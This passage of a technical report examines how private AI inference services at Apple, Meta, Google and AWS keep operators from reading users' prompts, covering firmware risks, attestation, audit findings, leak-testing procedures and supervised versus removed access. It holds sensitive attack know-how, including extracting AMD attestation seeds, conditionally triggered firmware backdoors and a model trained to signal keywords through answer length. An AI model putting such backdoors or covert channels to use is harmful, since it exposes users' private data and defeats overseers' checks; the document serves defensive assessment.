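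Version checks depend on keeping the seed of the chip's attestation keys secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract this seed from Milan processors using software alone. Someone with the seed should be able to create the key for any version and use it to sign an attestation claiming that a vulnerable machine is fully updated. AMD acknowledged the problem and asked the researchers to keep it confidential until 12 May 2026.

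Meta's list of authorised processors would stop an attacker from using a seed taken from a second-hand server, but it wouldn't stop an administrator from using one extracted from a listed machine, at least until Meta noticed and removed that machine. Meta doesn't state which generation of AMD processors it uses, so an assessor should ask.

### Management controllers, network cards and accelerators

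The management controller deserves more attention than it usually gets because it lets operators control a machine they can't otherwise reach. It can show the console, restart the machine and, typically, replace the BIOS. Memory encryption should stop it from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory, but the guest's launch digest doesn't cover the controller. The "firmware" in that digest is the guest's own startup program. A builder who has removed logins from the host should also disable the controller's remote console and virtual disks, accept only signed firmware for it, and leave operators able to do little more than turn the machine on and off.

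A network card can read and write a computer's memory directly, which lets it move data quickly. Some newer cards are small computers with their own operating system and their own administrators. The processor's IOMMU limits the damage a compromised card can do by restricting each device to certain areas of memory. Google lists it among its protections. Encryption that ends inside the guest also helps, because the card then handles only encrypted requests. A card on one of Meta's hosts would still be able to read approved logs and web searches on their way out, unless something else encrypts them.

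The accelerator matters more than either, because it holds the prompt in readable form. NVIDIA signs its GPUs' firmware and the guest checks the versions, but a dishonest NVIDIA employee could sign a malicious update. Meta considers this risk for all its suppliers, including the risk that insiders might push malicious updates to machines already in use, but it treats collusion with a hardware vendor to defeat attestation as out of scope.

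| Component | What malicious firmware could do | Main protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Change how the guest's instructions work | Signed updates, and minimum versions in the attestation | Flaws in the signature check, or a stolen chip secret |
| Management controller | Start the machine differently or replace the BIOS | Memory encryption; signed firmware; few remote functions | Attestations of the guest usually don't cover it |
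| Network card | Read unprotected memory, or copy traffic | The IOMMU, and encryption that ends inside the guest | The timing and size of traffic, and anything sent unencrypted |
| Accelerator | Read prompts, answers and weights | Signed firmware, and versions fixed in the guest's code | Trust in the company that signs the firmware |

### Two roots of trust

On Google Cloud, Apple adds two protections against compromised hardware.

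The first is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. A machine must be in the ledger even if it has a genuine chip with a valid key. This is meant to stop supply-chain attacks, such as adding a tampered server to the fleet. Apple and Google can't add a machine for a day and then erase the record without being noticed. The announcement doesn't explain whether phones check the ledger themselves or rely on Apple to do it.

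The second concerns components that could leak users' data if somebody compromised them. Their attestation has to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the chip or key that the other checks ultimately rely on. If, for example, both Intel's processor and Google's Titan chip had to attest to the same host software, an attacker with a stolen Intel key would still need to defeat Titan.

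*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* objects that adding vendors also adds firmware, attestation systems and supply chains that must be trusted. Whether the extra vendors help depends on how Apple combines them. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor's root of trust has a 2% chance of failing each year and that the failures are independent. If three vendors each vouch for a different component, and any one failure exposes users' data, the annual risk is about 5.9%. If two vendors must vouch for the same component, both roots must fail before data is exposed, and the annual risk for that component is 0.04%.

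Apple's design probably includes both arrangements. A prompt has to pass through Intel's processor and NVIDIA's GPU, and a second signature on the software doesn't help if either chip itself leaks data. The failures may not be independent either. Google makes the Titan chip, owns the servers and controls the building, so someone with physical access there could attack both roots of trust at once. Apple hasn't yet published which vendors vouch for which components, so outsiders can't work out how many of them an attacker would have to defeat.

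## Testing whether any operator path remains

Apple's node software contained a validation function that accepted everything (CVE-2026-20685), a flaw nobody could have found by reading a description of the design. To find such flaws, a tester has to attack a node as an operator could, with control of the host, the network and the deployment tools. The tester needs an exact copy of a production release, the same type of machine used in production, and made-up prompts.

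### A test procedure

1. Compare the image with the access inventory. The tester confirms that the image's hash is in the transparency log, then lists every program, account, key, listening service and driver in the image. Anything without an entry in the inventory is either a leftover to remove or a way in that the inventory missed. The tester should also list the devices on a running node, because the host can add some. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, NCC Group's review of WhatsApp's servers, found that a host could attach a virtual network card and the guest would switch it on. The card in their test had no network address but had already sent 67,536 packets.

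2. Try to start unapproved code. A harmless program that writes one known word to the log is enough. The tester tries to run it from every writable directory, then tries the same thing as a script, a shared library, a kernel module, a container and a model file. A production node has no shell from which to attempt this, so the tester has to use a research build. They must then confirm that whatever blocked each attempt is also in the production image.

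3. Change every input that the host supplies. The tester alters each one, leaves it out, replaces it with an old version, and swaps in a valid one meant for another purpose. They also add inputs that the node doesn't expect. Each time, either the node should refuse to start or the phone should refuse to connect. An error message isn't enough. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, the full Trail of Bits report, describe altering a file so that it no longer matched the log. The check failed and printed an error, and the main service started anyway.

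4. Force crashes. The tester crashes each program that handles prompts while it has prompts in memory, for example by filling the disk, using up the memory or sending an oversized request. They repeat this during startup, under heavy load and during shutdown, and keep every file that results.

5. Search everything exported for planted text. This includes logs, the names and values of metrics, crash reports, answers to diagnostic commands, console output and network traffic. The tester should collect it where operators would read it, because encryption may hide the text on the way there.

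The search should extend to the user's phone. Hess and colleagues found that the WhatsApp app could log the server's reply when the reply contained an error. Meta engineers with the right permissions can search the app's logs in readable form, so a reply could reach them without anyone accessing the node.

### Planting and finding the text

Each test prompt should contain a different random phrase, so that a match identifies the request that leaked. The tester should put the phrase at the beginning of some prompts and at the end of others, because error messages often include only the beginning of a prompt. The tester should also ask the model to repeat the phrase, so that leaked answers can be detected too.

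A leaked phrase may not appear in its original form. Logs often contain Base64, which encodes every three bytes as four characters, so the same phrase can appear in three different ways depending on where it starts within a three-byte group. The tester has to search for all three. They should also unpack any compressed files before searching, and look for the phrase's token numbers and fragments of it.

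The language of the planted phrase also matters. Meta's log filter exported the whole line if a developer had tagged a message in it as safe. It was supposed to drop any line containing characters outside ASCII, the basic set used for English, but Bakos Lang and colleagues found that it didn't. Meta fixed this in April 2025. Judging by the code in the researchers' report, a tagged line that quoted an English prompt would still have been exported. After that fix, a tester who planted only Arabic phrases could therefore have got a clean result from a filter that leaked English. Meta also resolved a separate finding that the filtering approach was fragile, which may have closed this gap.

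Before trusting any clean result, the tester should make a build that leaks one phrase on purpose and check that the search finds it.

The rarer the leak a tester wants to catch, the more requests the test needs. If a fault leaks one request in 10,000 at random, the chance that none of n independent requests is leaked is 0.9999ⁿ.

| Independent test requests | Chance of missing the leak |
|---|---|
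| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 46,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

If 30,000 requests produce no match, the tester can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below one in 10,000. That limit may be too high, because a node that handles ten requests a second would leak 86 prompts a day at that rate. To show with the same confidence that the node leaks less than one prompt a day, the tester needs about 2.6 million requests without a match, which takes three days at the node's normal speed.

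The requests also have to be independent. Sending one short question 30,000 times is closer to a single test, because every copy takes much the same path through the software. The tester should vary the requests' length, language and the features they use, as well as how many the node handles at once.

### Leaks that depend on a condition

Now suppose the node leaks only prompts longer than 100,000 characters, and one real request in 10,000 is that long. The leak rate in production is the same as before. But if all 30,000 test prompts are short, the test is certain to miss the leak, and adding a million more short prompts wouldn't help. The calculation works only if every test request has some chance of triggering the leak.

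The condition could also be an expired certificate, a rare GPU fault, a particular date or a diagnostic command that nobody sent during the test. Testers can create the conditions they think of, but a clean result doesn't rule out an operator path that opens under other conditions.

A malicious insider can add a backdoor that works only under a condition testers will almost certainly never meet. Hess and colleagues give the example of the guest's startup firmware, which checks a 32-byte hash of each file the guest needs to start. An engineer changes the firmware to compare only the first four bytes of the hash. If a tester alters one of those files at random, the firmware will miss the change only about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the node passes the test. But the engineer can generate billions of versions of a malicious file until one has a hash that starts with the right four bytes, and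 that file gives them root access.

Another example is a model trained to give unusually long answers when a prompt contains certain keywords. Someone watching the encrypted traffic could see which answers were long and infer which prompts contained the keywords. Testing with random planted phrases wouldn't reveal this, because the phrases wouldn't include the keywords.

Inspecting the software can catch the firmware change, because the shortened comparison is in the program even when nothing triggers it, but somebody still has to notice it. Inspecting a model is harder because its weights are only numbers, and nobody can find a hidden rule by reading them.

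### What reviewers found at Meta

Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on WhatsApp's servers in February 2025, using Meta's source code and real machines with modified hypervisors. NCC Group spent 115 person-days in the first half of 2025, mostly reading source code. Its report has 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. Trail of Bits' public summary, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists its 28 findings but not which ones Meta fixed, so an assessor needs the full report.

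The table covers the main findings that bear on operator access. A dash means that the team didn't report the problem.

| Route | Trail of Bits' rating | NCC Group's rating | Status in the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host adds a malicious library through a settings file | High | Low | Fixed |
| Host supplies an ACPI table that writes to the guest's memory | High | – | Fixed |
| Insider copies a node's attestation and key and reuses them elsewhere | High | Low | Fixed |
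| Insider makes outdated AMD firmware look current | High | Low | Fixed |
| Insider fakes a node with a key extracted from any AMD chip | High | Low | Partly fixed |
| Insider uses software with a log entry meant for another purpose, such as testing | High | Low | Fixed |
| One engineer alters the startup firmware unnoticed | High | – | Partly fixed |
| Servers use a GPU without verifying its attestation | High | – | Fixed |
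| Host attacks the guest through unnecessary input and output ports | Medium | – | Fixed |
| Host attaches a network card that can carry data out | – | Medium | Fixed |
| Insider keeps using an old, vulnerable release | Informational | Medium | Fixed |
| Modified node leaves out its log signature, and the app skips the check | – | Low | Fixed |
| Server starts although a logged file has failed its check | Low | – | Fixed |
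| Insider renames files in a logged package without changing its hash | Low | – | Not fixed |
| Host uses crafted file names to put files in the wrong place | Informational | – | Fixed |
| Model files run code as they load | Informational | – | Fixed |
| Intruder changes any program in the guest until it restarts | – | Low | Risk accepted |
| Intruder in the guest reads its private TLS key | – | Low | Risk accepted |
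| Tagged log lines containing non-ASCII text leave the guest | – | Low | Fixed |
| WhatsApp app logs error replies from the server | Low | – | Not fixed |
| Model signals keywords through the length of its answers | Low | Informational | Not fixed |

The teams' ratings differ because they measure severity differently, and sometimes because one team saw a danger that the other missed. In the same settings file, Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed that the host could change network addresses and port numbers, while Hess and colleagues noticed that the file could also name a library, which the guest would then load as root. An insider could get the library into the guest by giving it a name ending in ".json", because the guest's startup script would copy it in with the transparency records. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings, with values of up to 50 characters and no punctuation except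 underscores, hyphens and dots.

The ACPI test shows how a reviewer can prove a serious flaw harmlessly. Hess and colleagues wrote a table that put 0xDEADBEEF at a chosen address, started the guest with that table, and found the number in the guest's memory. The table hadn't changed the launch digest, so nothing in the digest would have caused a phone to reject the node.

They also confirmed that WhatsApp rejects nodes whose AMD policy allows debugging. At the time, it accepted some other risky settings, including one that allows memory attached over CXL, a fast connection for add-on devices. An insider with physical access might use such a device to tamper with the guest's encrypted memory. Meta replied that its kernel didn't yet support the remaining restrictions.

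The most important unresolved issue is probably the key extracted from an AMD chip, because such keys were already freely available online. Meta has since published a list of its authorised machines, which it considers sufficient protection for now, and plans to add a stronger cryptographic check in future designs.

Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could access users' data during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. But they didn't review the log filter or the host protections, both of which Meta was still developing. Meta also releases a new base image most weeks, so it has released dozens since the two teams examined the software. Their reports are therefore good evidence about the design, but less so about the current release.

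### What reviewers found at Google

NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, but the review excluded the platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP. The servers that receive and route requests run on that platform, so the review can't show whether a hostile host could get into them. Trail of Bits showed that this was possible at Meta.

Only one listed finding, the informational one about error output in Google's crash tool, directly concerned operator access. NCC Group marked it "Reported", which doesn't confirm that it was fixed.

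The reviewers also briefly examined more than 370 internal services that the system's programs are allowed to contact. They found few obvious privacy problems but flagged some connections for Google to recheck. Google acknowledges that the restrictions on which services a program can contact guard only against accidents, since a malicious program could ignore them.

NCC Group concluded that users have strong protection from a rogue administrator but not from Google acting as a whole. Google's central system for authorising servers, Borg Prime, could approve a modified server that copied users' data elsewhere. The reviewers think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because the company that designs the chips could always build in a way to extract data.

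Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to check any of this. One of the checking tools also repeated back whatever text it received, so a crafted input could make a fake entry look valid. Google says it has fixed this flaw.

### Apple's SOC 3 reports

Apple hires the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine the system that prepares its servers for use. Every quarter, Apple issues a SOC 3 report, which briefly summarizes an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls. Each report covers the previous 12 months.

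In its report for the year to 30 April 2026, EY concludes that Apple's controls were effective for this provisioning system, which decides which servers receive the certificate that identifies them as genuine. Staff from three separate Apple teams must take part whenever Apple issues certificates, and each server has to pass five checks. The process also compares the server's software measurements with the transparency log. These controls make it hard for one employee to add a tampered machine to the service.

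EY gives no opinion on Apple's AI services or on its wider cybersecurity programme. It didn't examine physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix or NEXTDC, whose data centres Apple uses alongside its own. Apple instead reviews those companies' audit reports once a year. The system EY examined uses Apple's own chips, so the opinion doesn't cover the machines in Google's data centres.

EY's report mentions operator access in a list of Apple's commitments. Before a node handles users' data, it enters Restricted Execution Mode, which allows only programs with an approved policy to run and blocks debugging and administrative commands. But the report describes no test of this mode. EY intends the report only for Apple's management, enterprise customers and members of a security research programme, and its terms forbid anyone else to rely on it.

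Searching Apple's published image for a shell gives a researcher direct evidence about operator access, but it doesn't show whether somebody opened the server on its way to the data centre. The provisioning checks should catch that kind of tampering. Researchers can also test the release's behaviour by running it in Apple's research environment, trying to start a program and seeing whether the node blocks it. These tests could still miss a leak that depends on heavy load or on the real server's hardware.

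### Missing source code and unreproducible builds

Outside researchers mostly have to work from compiled programs. Hess and colleagues rated this problem as high severity at Meta, because changing a single instruction in one program could create a backdoor. At the time, an engineer compiled the guest's startup firmware by hand, so even Meta's security staff might never have discovered a malicious change. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where each part comes from. That helps Meta's staff and the reviewers it hires, but the public still can't rebuild the image from source and compare the result with Meta's.

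Trail of Bits asked Meta to publish source code wherever possible, to release tools for running the images on ordinary cloud services, and to set a maximum delay before publishing each image. Bakos Lang and colleagues also want open source code and reproducible builds for everything. For the models and prompts that Meta keeps private, they suggest leaving copies with an independent organisation, which could later prove what the servers had been running. Meta says it is working to make its builds easier to reproduce.

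Dittmar and colleagues have the same complaint about Apple's builds.

The next table lists the evidence an assessor should request for each claim. The Google entries reflect the arrangements NCC Group described in November 2025.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The node has no shell or debugger | A search of the production image, with its hash matched to the log | Apple's own nodes: anyone. Meta: eligible researchers. Google: auditors it admits. AWS: only AWS and anyone it admits |
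| The node refuses unapproved code | Attempts to run code on a research copy, and inspection of the code that blocks them | Apple: anyone with a suitable Mac. Meta: eligible researchers who can get the guest running |
| The host can't debug the guest | The policy in a signed attestation, and the app's check of it | Meta: users who export a report, and researchers who examine the app |
| The host can't add code through the files it supplies | Tests with a modified host | Meta and its hired reviewers; other researchers if they have the right hardware |
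| Nobody can log in to the host | The host's software, and proof that the machine runs it | Apple on Google Cloud: researchers, once Apple provides everything it has promised. Meta: only Meta and reviewers it admits |
| Logs and crash reports contain no prompts | Planted-text tests that search every destination | The company for the live service; researchers for a copy |
| The programs match their source code | A reproducible build | Nobody outside the company for the full Apple or Meta image |
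| Nobody tampered with a server before it entered service | Inspection records and an audit of the provisioning process | Apple and EY; the public sees only EY's opinion |
| No hidden condition opens a channel | No test can prove this; inspecting the code and testing more conditions reduce the doubt | Anyone with the programs, and more easily anyone with the source code |

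## Weighing removal against supervised access

The main alternative to removing operator access is to supervise it. An engineer asks for permission to access a production machine, a second person approves the request, the access expires, and the company logs what the engineer did. Google rules out human access to user data on Private AI Compute, but it supervises access across its ordinary production systems. Google and Microsoft also let business customers approve or refuse some requests.

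### How supervised access works

Under the internal rules Google described in June 2024, an engineer who is eligible for a privileged role has none of its powers until another authorised person approves a request. The grant typically lasts less than a day. Most staff can't open a shell on a production machine. Instead, they send commands to a safe proxy, a program that checks each command against a policy and runs it for them. The proxy immediately runs harmless commands, such as checking how busy a machine is, and holds riskier ones until a colleague approves them.

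A few low-level infrastructure teams at Google can still open a shell to debug the hardest faults, with a colleague's approval. Google keeps a complete transcript of each session. As a last resort, if engineers are locked out of their own systems, one person can log in alone using a key that Google stores offline in tamper-resistant hardware.

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox also requires the customer's approval. On Microsoft 365, where it also covers conversations with the AI assistant Copilot, a support engineer files a request with the ticket number and the time needed. A Microsoft manager must approve it, then the customer. According to Microsoft, the engineer can use only pre-approved commands, and the customer can search a log of what the engineer did. Microsoft lists its OpenAI service among those covered by the version for Azure, its cloud. Google's equivalent is Access Approval. According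 to Google's *Overview of Access Approval*, each request carries a cryptographic signature, and customers can revoke an approval at any time.

| Product | Limits on access | When staff can get in without the customer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Lockbox, Microsoft 365 | 12 hours to approve; at most four hours of access | Legal demands |
| Customer Lockbox, Azure | Four days to approve; access for the period stated in the request | Emergencies, security and abuse investigations, accidental exposure, legal demands |
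| Customer Lockbox, Power Platform (Microsoft's tools for building business apps) | Four days to approve; eight hours of access, which the customer can't revoke | Emergencies, accidental exposure, legal demands, and manual review of data shared for Copilot features |
| Google Access Approval | The customer can revoke approval | Some urgent outages, and legal demands that Google may not disclose |

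The emergency exceptions matter because engineers most want access during an outage. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) still listed the Azure exceptions in April. Google logs its automatic approvals and turns them off for customers on two of its stricter data sovereignty arrangements. Those customers get a firmer guarantee but accept that an outage might last longer.

Microsoft's *Securely access customer data by using Customer Lockbox in Power Platform* also excludes AI features that run on Azure OpenAI, unless a feature's documentation says otherwise.

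Customer approval is also a poor fit for inference servers. It works best for data that belongs to one customer, such as a mailbox or a storage bucket, whereas a busy node can hold prompts from many customers at once. An engineer who opens a shell to find out why the node is slow can't wait for all of them to agree. In the nearest case in Microsoft's Azure documentation, a network team that happens to see customers' data while capturing traffic for troubleshooting doesn't need a Lockbox request. The operator of a consumer chatbot would have to ask users one by one, so in practice the second approver would be another employee.

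### What supervision preserves and what it can't prevent

With supervised access, engineers can still investigate questions that nobody anticipated before the release, repair a running machine, and inspect the request that is crashing it. Google says shells survived so long on its machines because engineers sometimes needed them for debugging, they helped new staff understand how the systems worked, and the more sophisticated tools might not be available in a disaster.

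Good supervision also reduces most of the risks of privileged access. An engineer who knows that a colleague will read the transcript is much less likely to look up a former partner. A thief with a stolen login still has to get a request approved. Supervision helps least with a legal order, because the company can approve its own request to comply.

Recording an operator's session reveals misuse only after someone has seen the data. Suppose an engineer with approval to investigate a slow node runs a command that prints a request in progress. Monitoring software might flag the command within seconds, and the company might end the session a minute later. By then the engineer has read the prompt and perhaps photographed the screen. The company can discipline the engineer and warn the user, but it can't undo the disclosure. Google describes detection from logged shell commands as "inherently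 reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation".

Access logs may also fail to show what an operator did. Google's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* describes the records that Google Cloud customers receive when Google staff access their content. Each entry gives the time, the resource, the reason, and the operator's job family and country. If the job title is "Support Agent", the operator is an AI agent. An entry marked as a data read confirms only that the operator had permission to read customer data, not that they read it. Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* adds that customers get no entry when the law forbids Google to tell them, or when the access comes from Google's standard automated systems.

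A complete transcript of a session on an inference node contains every prompt that appeared on the engineer's screen, so the company has to protect its recordings as carefully as the node.

A safe proxy is better than a recording because it can stop a command before it runs. But the approver sees only the command, and can't tell from a harmless-looking request to display the last hundred lines of a log whether those lines contain prompts. An approval system outside the node has the same weakness as Meta's access list for diagnostic commands, because whoever controls it can approve anything.

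### What removal costs

None of the four private inference services appears to have published what it spent on removing access, or how much longer its incidents now last. Public accounts describe the kinds of work involved but give no figures.

The first drawback of removing access is having to build tools before anyone needs them. Google says that removing direct human access to production requires extensive automation, new safe interfaces and resilient approval systems. Some existing tools also have to be replaced. Meta's usual structured-logging software isn't open source, so the company uses an open-source alternative for its protected guests.

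Then someone has to review what those tools export. At Meta, the owners of each service do this, and they also have to recheck their lists of permitted log messages regularly. The work grows with the number of services. If ten teams each propose two new fields a week, and two people spend an hour each on every field, the reviews take 40 hours a week, which is a full-time job.

Removing access also slows diagnosis. AWS removed logins from its Nitro hosts before it built Mantle, and it accepts that its engineers sometimes can't debug a subtle fault where it occurs. Instead, they have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. AWS calls these cases rare and thinks the trade-off is right, but it doesn't say how many there are or how long they take. It also says it has to test more thoroughly before each release because it can't rely on fixing things afterwards.

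The best account from an AI company concerns restricted access rather than removal. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made its Claude models give worse answers between August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open the investigation that found the bugs until late that month. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

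It is unclear how much of the delay came from these controls. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the problem, the early complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and the three bugs came close together.

Removal also requires more releases, since each new diagnostic field or fix has to go out in one. It requires more machines too, because old and new nodes run side by side during an update. A service with 100 nodes that replaces five at a time needs 5% spare capacity, while a service with four nodes needs at least one spare, or 25%. The spare machines may be hard to use for anything else. Google's ordinary production systems keep sensitive work on separate groups of machines, and moving a machine between groups means emptying it, restarting it and putting it through Google's most thorough cleaning process.

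Finally, engineers who learned their jobs by logging in to servers need training in diagnosing faults from counters and practice in replacing nodes instead of repairing them. Google still allows shells on test machines for teams developing hardware and low-level software, and a company that removes production access could use similar machines for training.

Supervised access has its own drawbacks, so comparing removal with an unrestricted login would be unfair. Google says that safe proxies take effort to maintain, can stop everyone's work if they fail, and depend on policies that may contain mistakes. Engineers may also resent the proxies. Microsoft warns Power Platform customers that an outage could last longer while it waits for their approval. If the only approver is asleep, an engineer may lose more time waiting than working without a shell.

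### Can removing access improve reliability?

People with shell access cause outages as well as fix them. Czapiński and Wolafka, two Google engineers, gave examples in a 2019 conference talk. In one, an engineer means to shut down a service in a cluster that has no users, but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts it down in a busy one. In another, an engineer writes a quick script to restart some servers and delete old data, and a mistake in a wildcard makes it run on every machine.

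*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a rule for every change to Google's production systems. Either automation makes the change, software checks it first, or a person makes it through an emergency route that leaves an audit trail. The software can block attempts to stop a service that still has users and limit how many servers restart at once.

The need for such a rule grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assumed that a healthy on-call team has 14 people and that each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake. The chance of at least one such outage among n people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1.4% for one team and 75% for the 1,400 people who look after 100 services. The 0.1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a practice that seems safe in one team can be dangerous across a large company.

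Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. To get this figure, its engineers set criteria for which outages to include, examined a sample of post-mortems (written reviews of past incidents) and extrapolated to the rest. Czapiński and Wolafka said the savings from avoided outages were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system, but gave no amounts.

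The estimate is plausible, but it has several weaknesses. Google's engineers judged afterwards what would have happened, and didn't compare outages before and after the change. The people presenting the figure were also promoting the project. "Prevented or mitigated" could mean an outage never happened or was only somewhat smaller. The figure is also a share of the outages "in scope", and the talk doesn't include the number left out. If only half of all outages were in scope, the share of the total would be about 6.5%.

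More importantly, these systems kept emergency access. If the approval system fails, an engineer can ask to act alone, which should alert the security team. If the proxy itself fails, engineers can temporarily regain their former direct access. The 13% is therefore evidence for stopping routine manual changes, and a company with supervised access can get the same benefit. It isn't evidence for removing the emergency route as well. The figure also concerns people who make changes, whereas much of the danger to prompts comes from people who only read them.

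Removal may still help by making the rule impossible to evade. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often teams use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, presumably because some teams do. Without a login, engineers under pressure can't go back to running quick scripts by hand and have to improve the automation.

Automation can fail on a larger scale than a person can, as Facebook's faulty checking tool showed in 2021. Czapiński and Wolafka reply that a company has to fix a mistake in its automation only once, while new people keep joining and repeating old mistakes.

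### A downtime budget

A builder can estimate whether a service would still meet its availability target with the slower recoveries. A target of 99.9% allows 8.76 hours of downtime in a year of 8,760 hours. Suppose the service has twelve serious incidents a year, and that without a shell one in ten takes two hours longer to fix. The expected extra downtime is 12 × 0.1 × 2 = 2.4 hours, or about 27% of the allowance. If all twelve take two hours longer, the extra downtime is 24 hours, and the service misses its target even with no other downtime.

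The incidents would cause some downtime anyway. The next table assumes 30 minutes of downtime per incident, or six hours a year. All the inputs are invented except the 13%, which is Google's estimate. The table generously treats that 13% as outages that never happen.

| Scenario | Extra hours from removal | Total downtime | Meets 99.9%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers keep access | 0 | 6.0 hours | Yes |
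| One incident in ten takes two hours longer | 2.4 | 8.4 hours | Just |
| One in four takes two hours longer | 6.0 | 12.0 hours | No |
| All twelve take two hours longer | 24.0 | 30.0 hours | No |
| One in ten takes two hours longer, but there are 13% fewer incidents | 2.1 | 7.3 hours | Yes |

In the last row, avoiding 13% of incidents makes up for less than half the time lost to slower recoveries. A service whose engineers already make few manual changes would gain even less.

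However, the table counts every extra hour as a complete outage. Many faults affect only some requests, and operators can often divert traffic or return to an earlier release before they understand the cause. If only 5% of requests fail during the extra 24 hours, that equals 1.2 hours of full downtime. The incidents that add the most downtime are those that stop the whole service and that operators can't end by replacing nodes or undoing a change.

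The share of incidents that need a shell matters most, and a company can estimate it before removing access by reviewing the past year's incidents for anything engineers learned or did through a shell that they couldn't have with the remaining tools. Twelve incidents are a small sample, though. Even if none of them needed a shell, the true share could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence), which would mean losing 5.3 hours a year. Running drills without shell access would provide more evidence.

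### Which to choose

Removing operator access makes most sense when a single disclosure would do serious, irreversible harm, as with private messages or medical questions. Supervised access is usually enough for a server that summarises published documents, because an engineer who reads the prompts learns little. A company with both kinds of data could keep them on separate nodes, although dividing its machines would lose some efficiency.

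New software fails in ways its builders haven't anticipated, and without a shell, engineers may need a new release to answer each unexpected question. Google similarly says that its rule requiring production software to come from reviewed code can slow the early development of new systems. While the software is new, a sensible builder would use supervised access, with test traffic or volunteers who know that engineers may see their prompts.

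From there, a company could follow Google's steps. Google first recorded how its staff used shells, then required a second person's approval, and replaced shell use for common tasks with narrow commands. It still audits grants of emergency access to find which new tools would make them unnecessary. A company that does this can remove the login once engineers have gone several months without needing it. Until then, it shouldn't tell users that its operators can't access the servers.

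The case for removing operator access is stronger in a large fleet, because losing one node hardly matters, the cost of the diagnostic tools is spread over many machines, and there are more operators who might make a mistake or misuse their access. For a company with three nodes and two engineers, building the tools may cost more than running the service. It would probably do better to rent capacity from a provider that has already removed access, if such a provider can run its model.

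Some organisations are legally required to examine how people use their services. The reasons Google records for viewing customers' content include investigating abuse and checking compliance with rules such as those against money laundering. A company that must read particular conversations can't promise that nobody will read them.

Microsoft offers a compromise on Foundry, its service for running AI models. Microsoft says software flags possible abuse, and authorised employees can read flagged prompts on secured workstations after a manager approves each request. Customers can apply to turn off prompt storage and human review for this purpose, though automated checks may continue. If those checks find signs of serious or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on.

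A duty to investigate doesn't always require access to the node. A bank that must keep records of its staff's chatbot conversations could save them in its own systems, where its investigators can read them, and still use an inference service that shuts out the provider's operators.

**Whether customers need proof.** Under supervised access, customers can compare Microsoft's emails with its history of requests, and read auditors' reports. These checks can confirm that the requests customers know about followed the process, but can't rule out access that bypassed it and left no record. AWS (2026) says its service terms include the restrictions on operator access to Nitro. Those terms give customers grounds for a claim if AWS breaks them, but don't give customers a way to detect a breach.

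Supervised access may satisfy a customer who trusts the provider. But a customer who has to show a regulator or its own users that the provider's staff can't read prompts needs a node without a login, software that outsiders can inspect, and an attestation that the customer's device checks before it sends anything.
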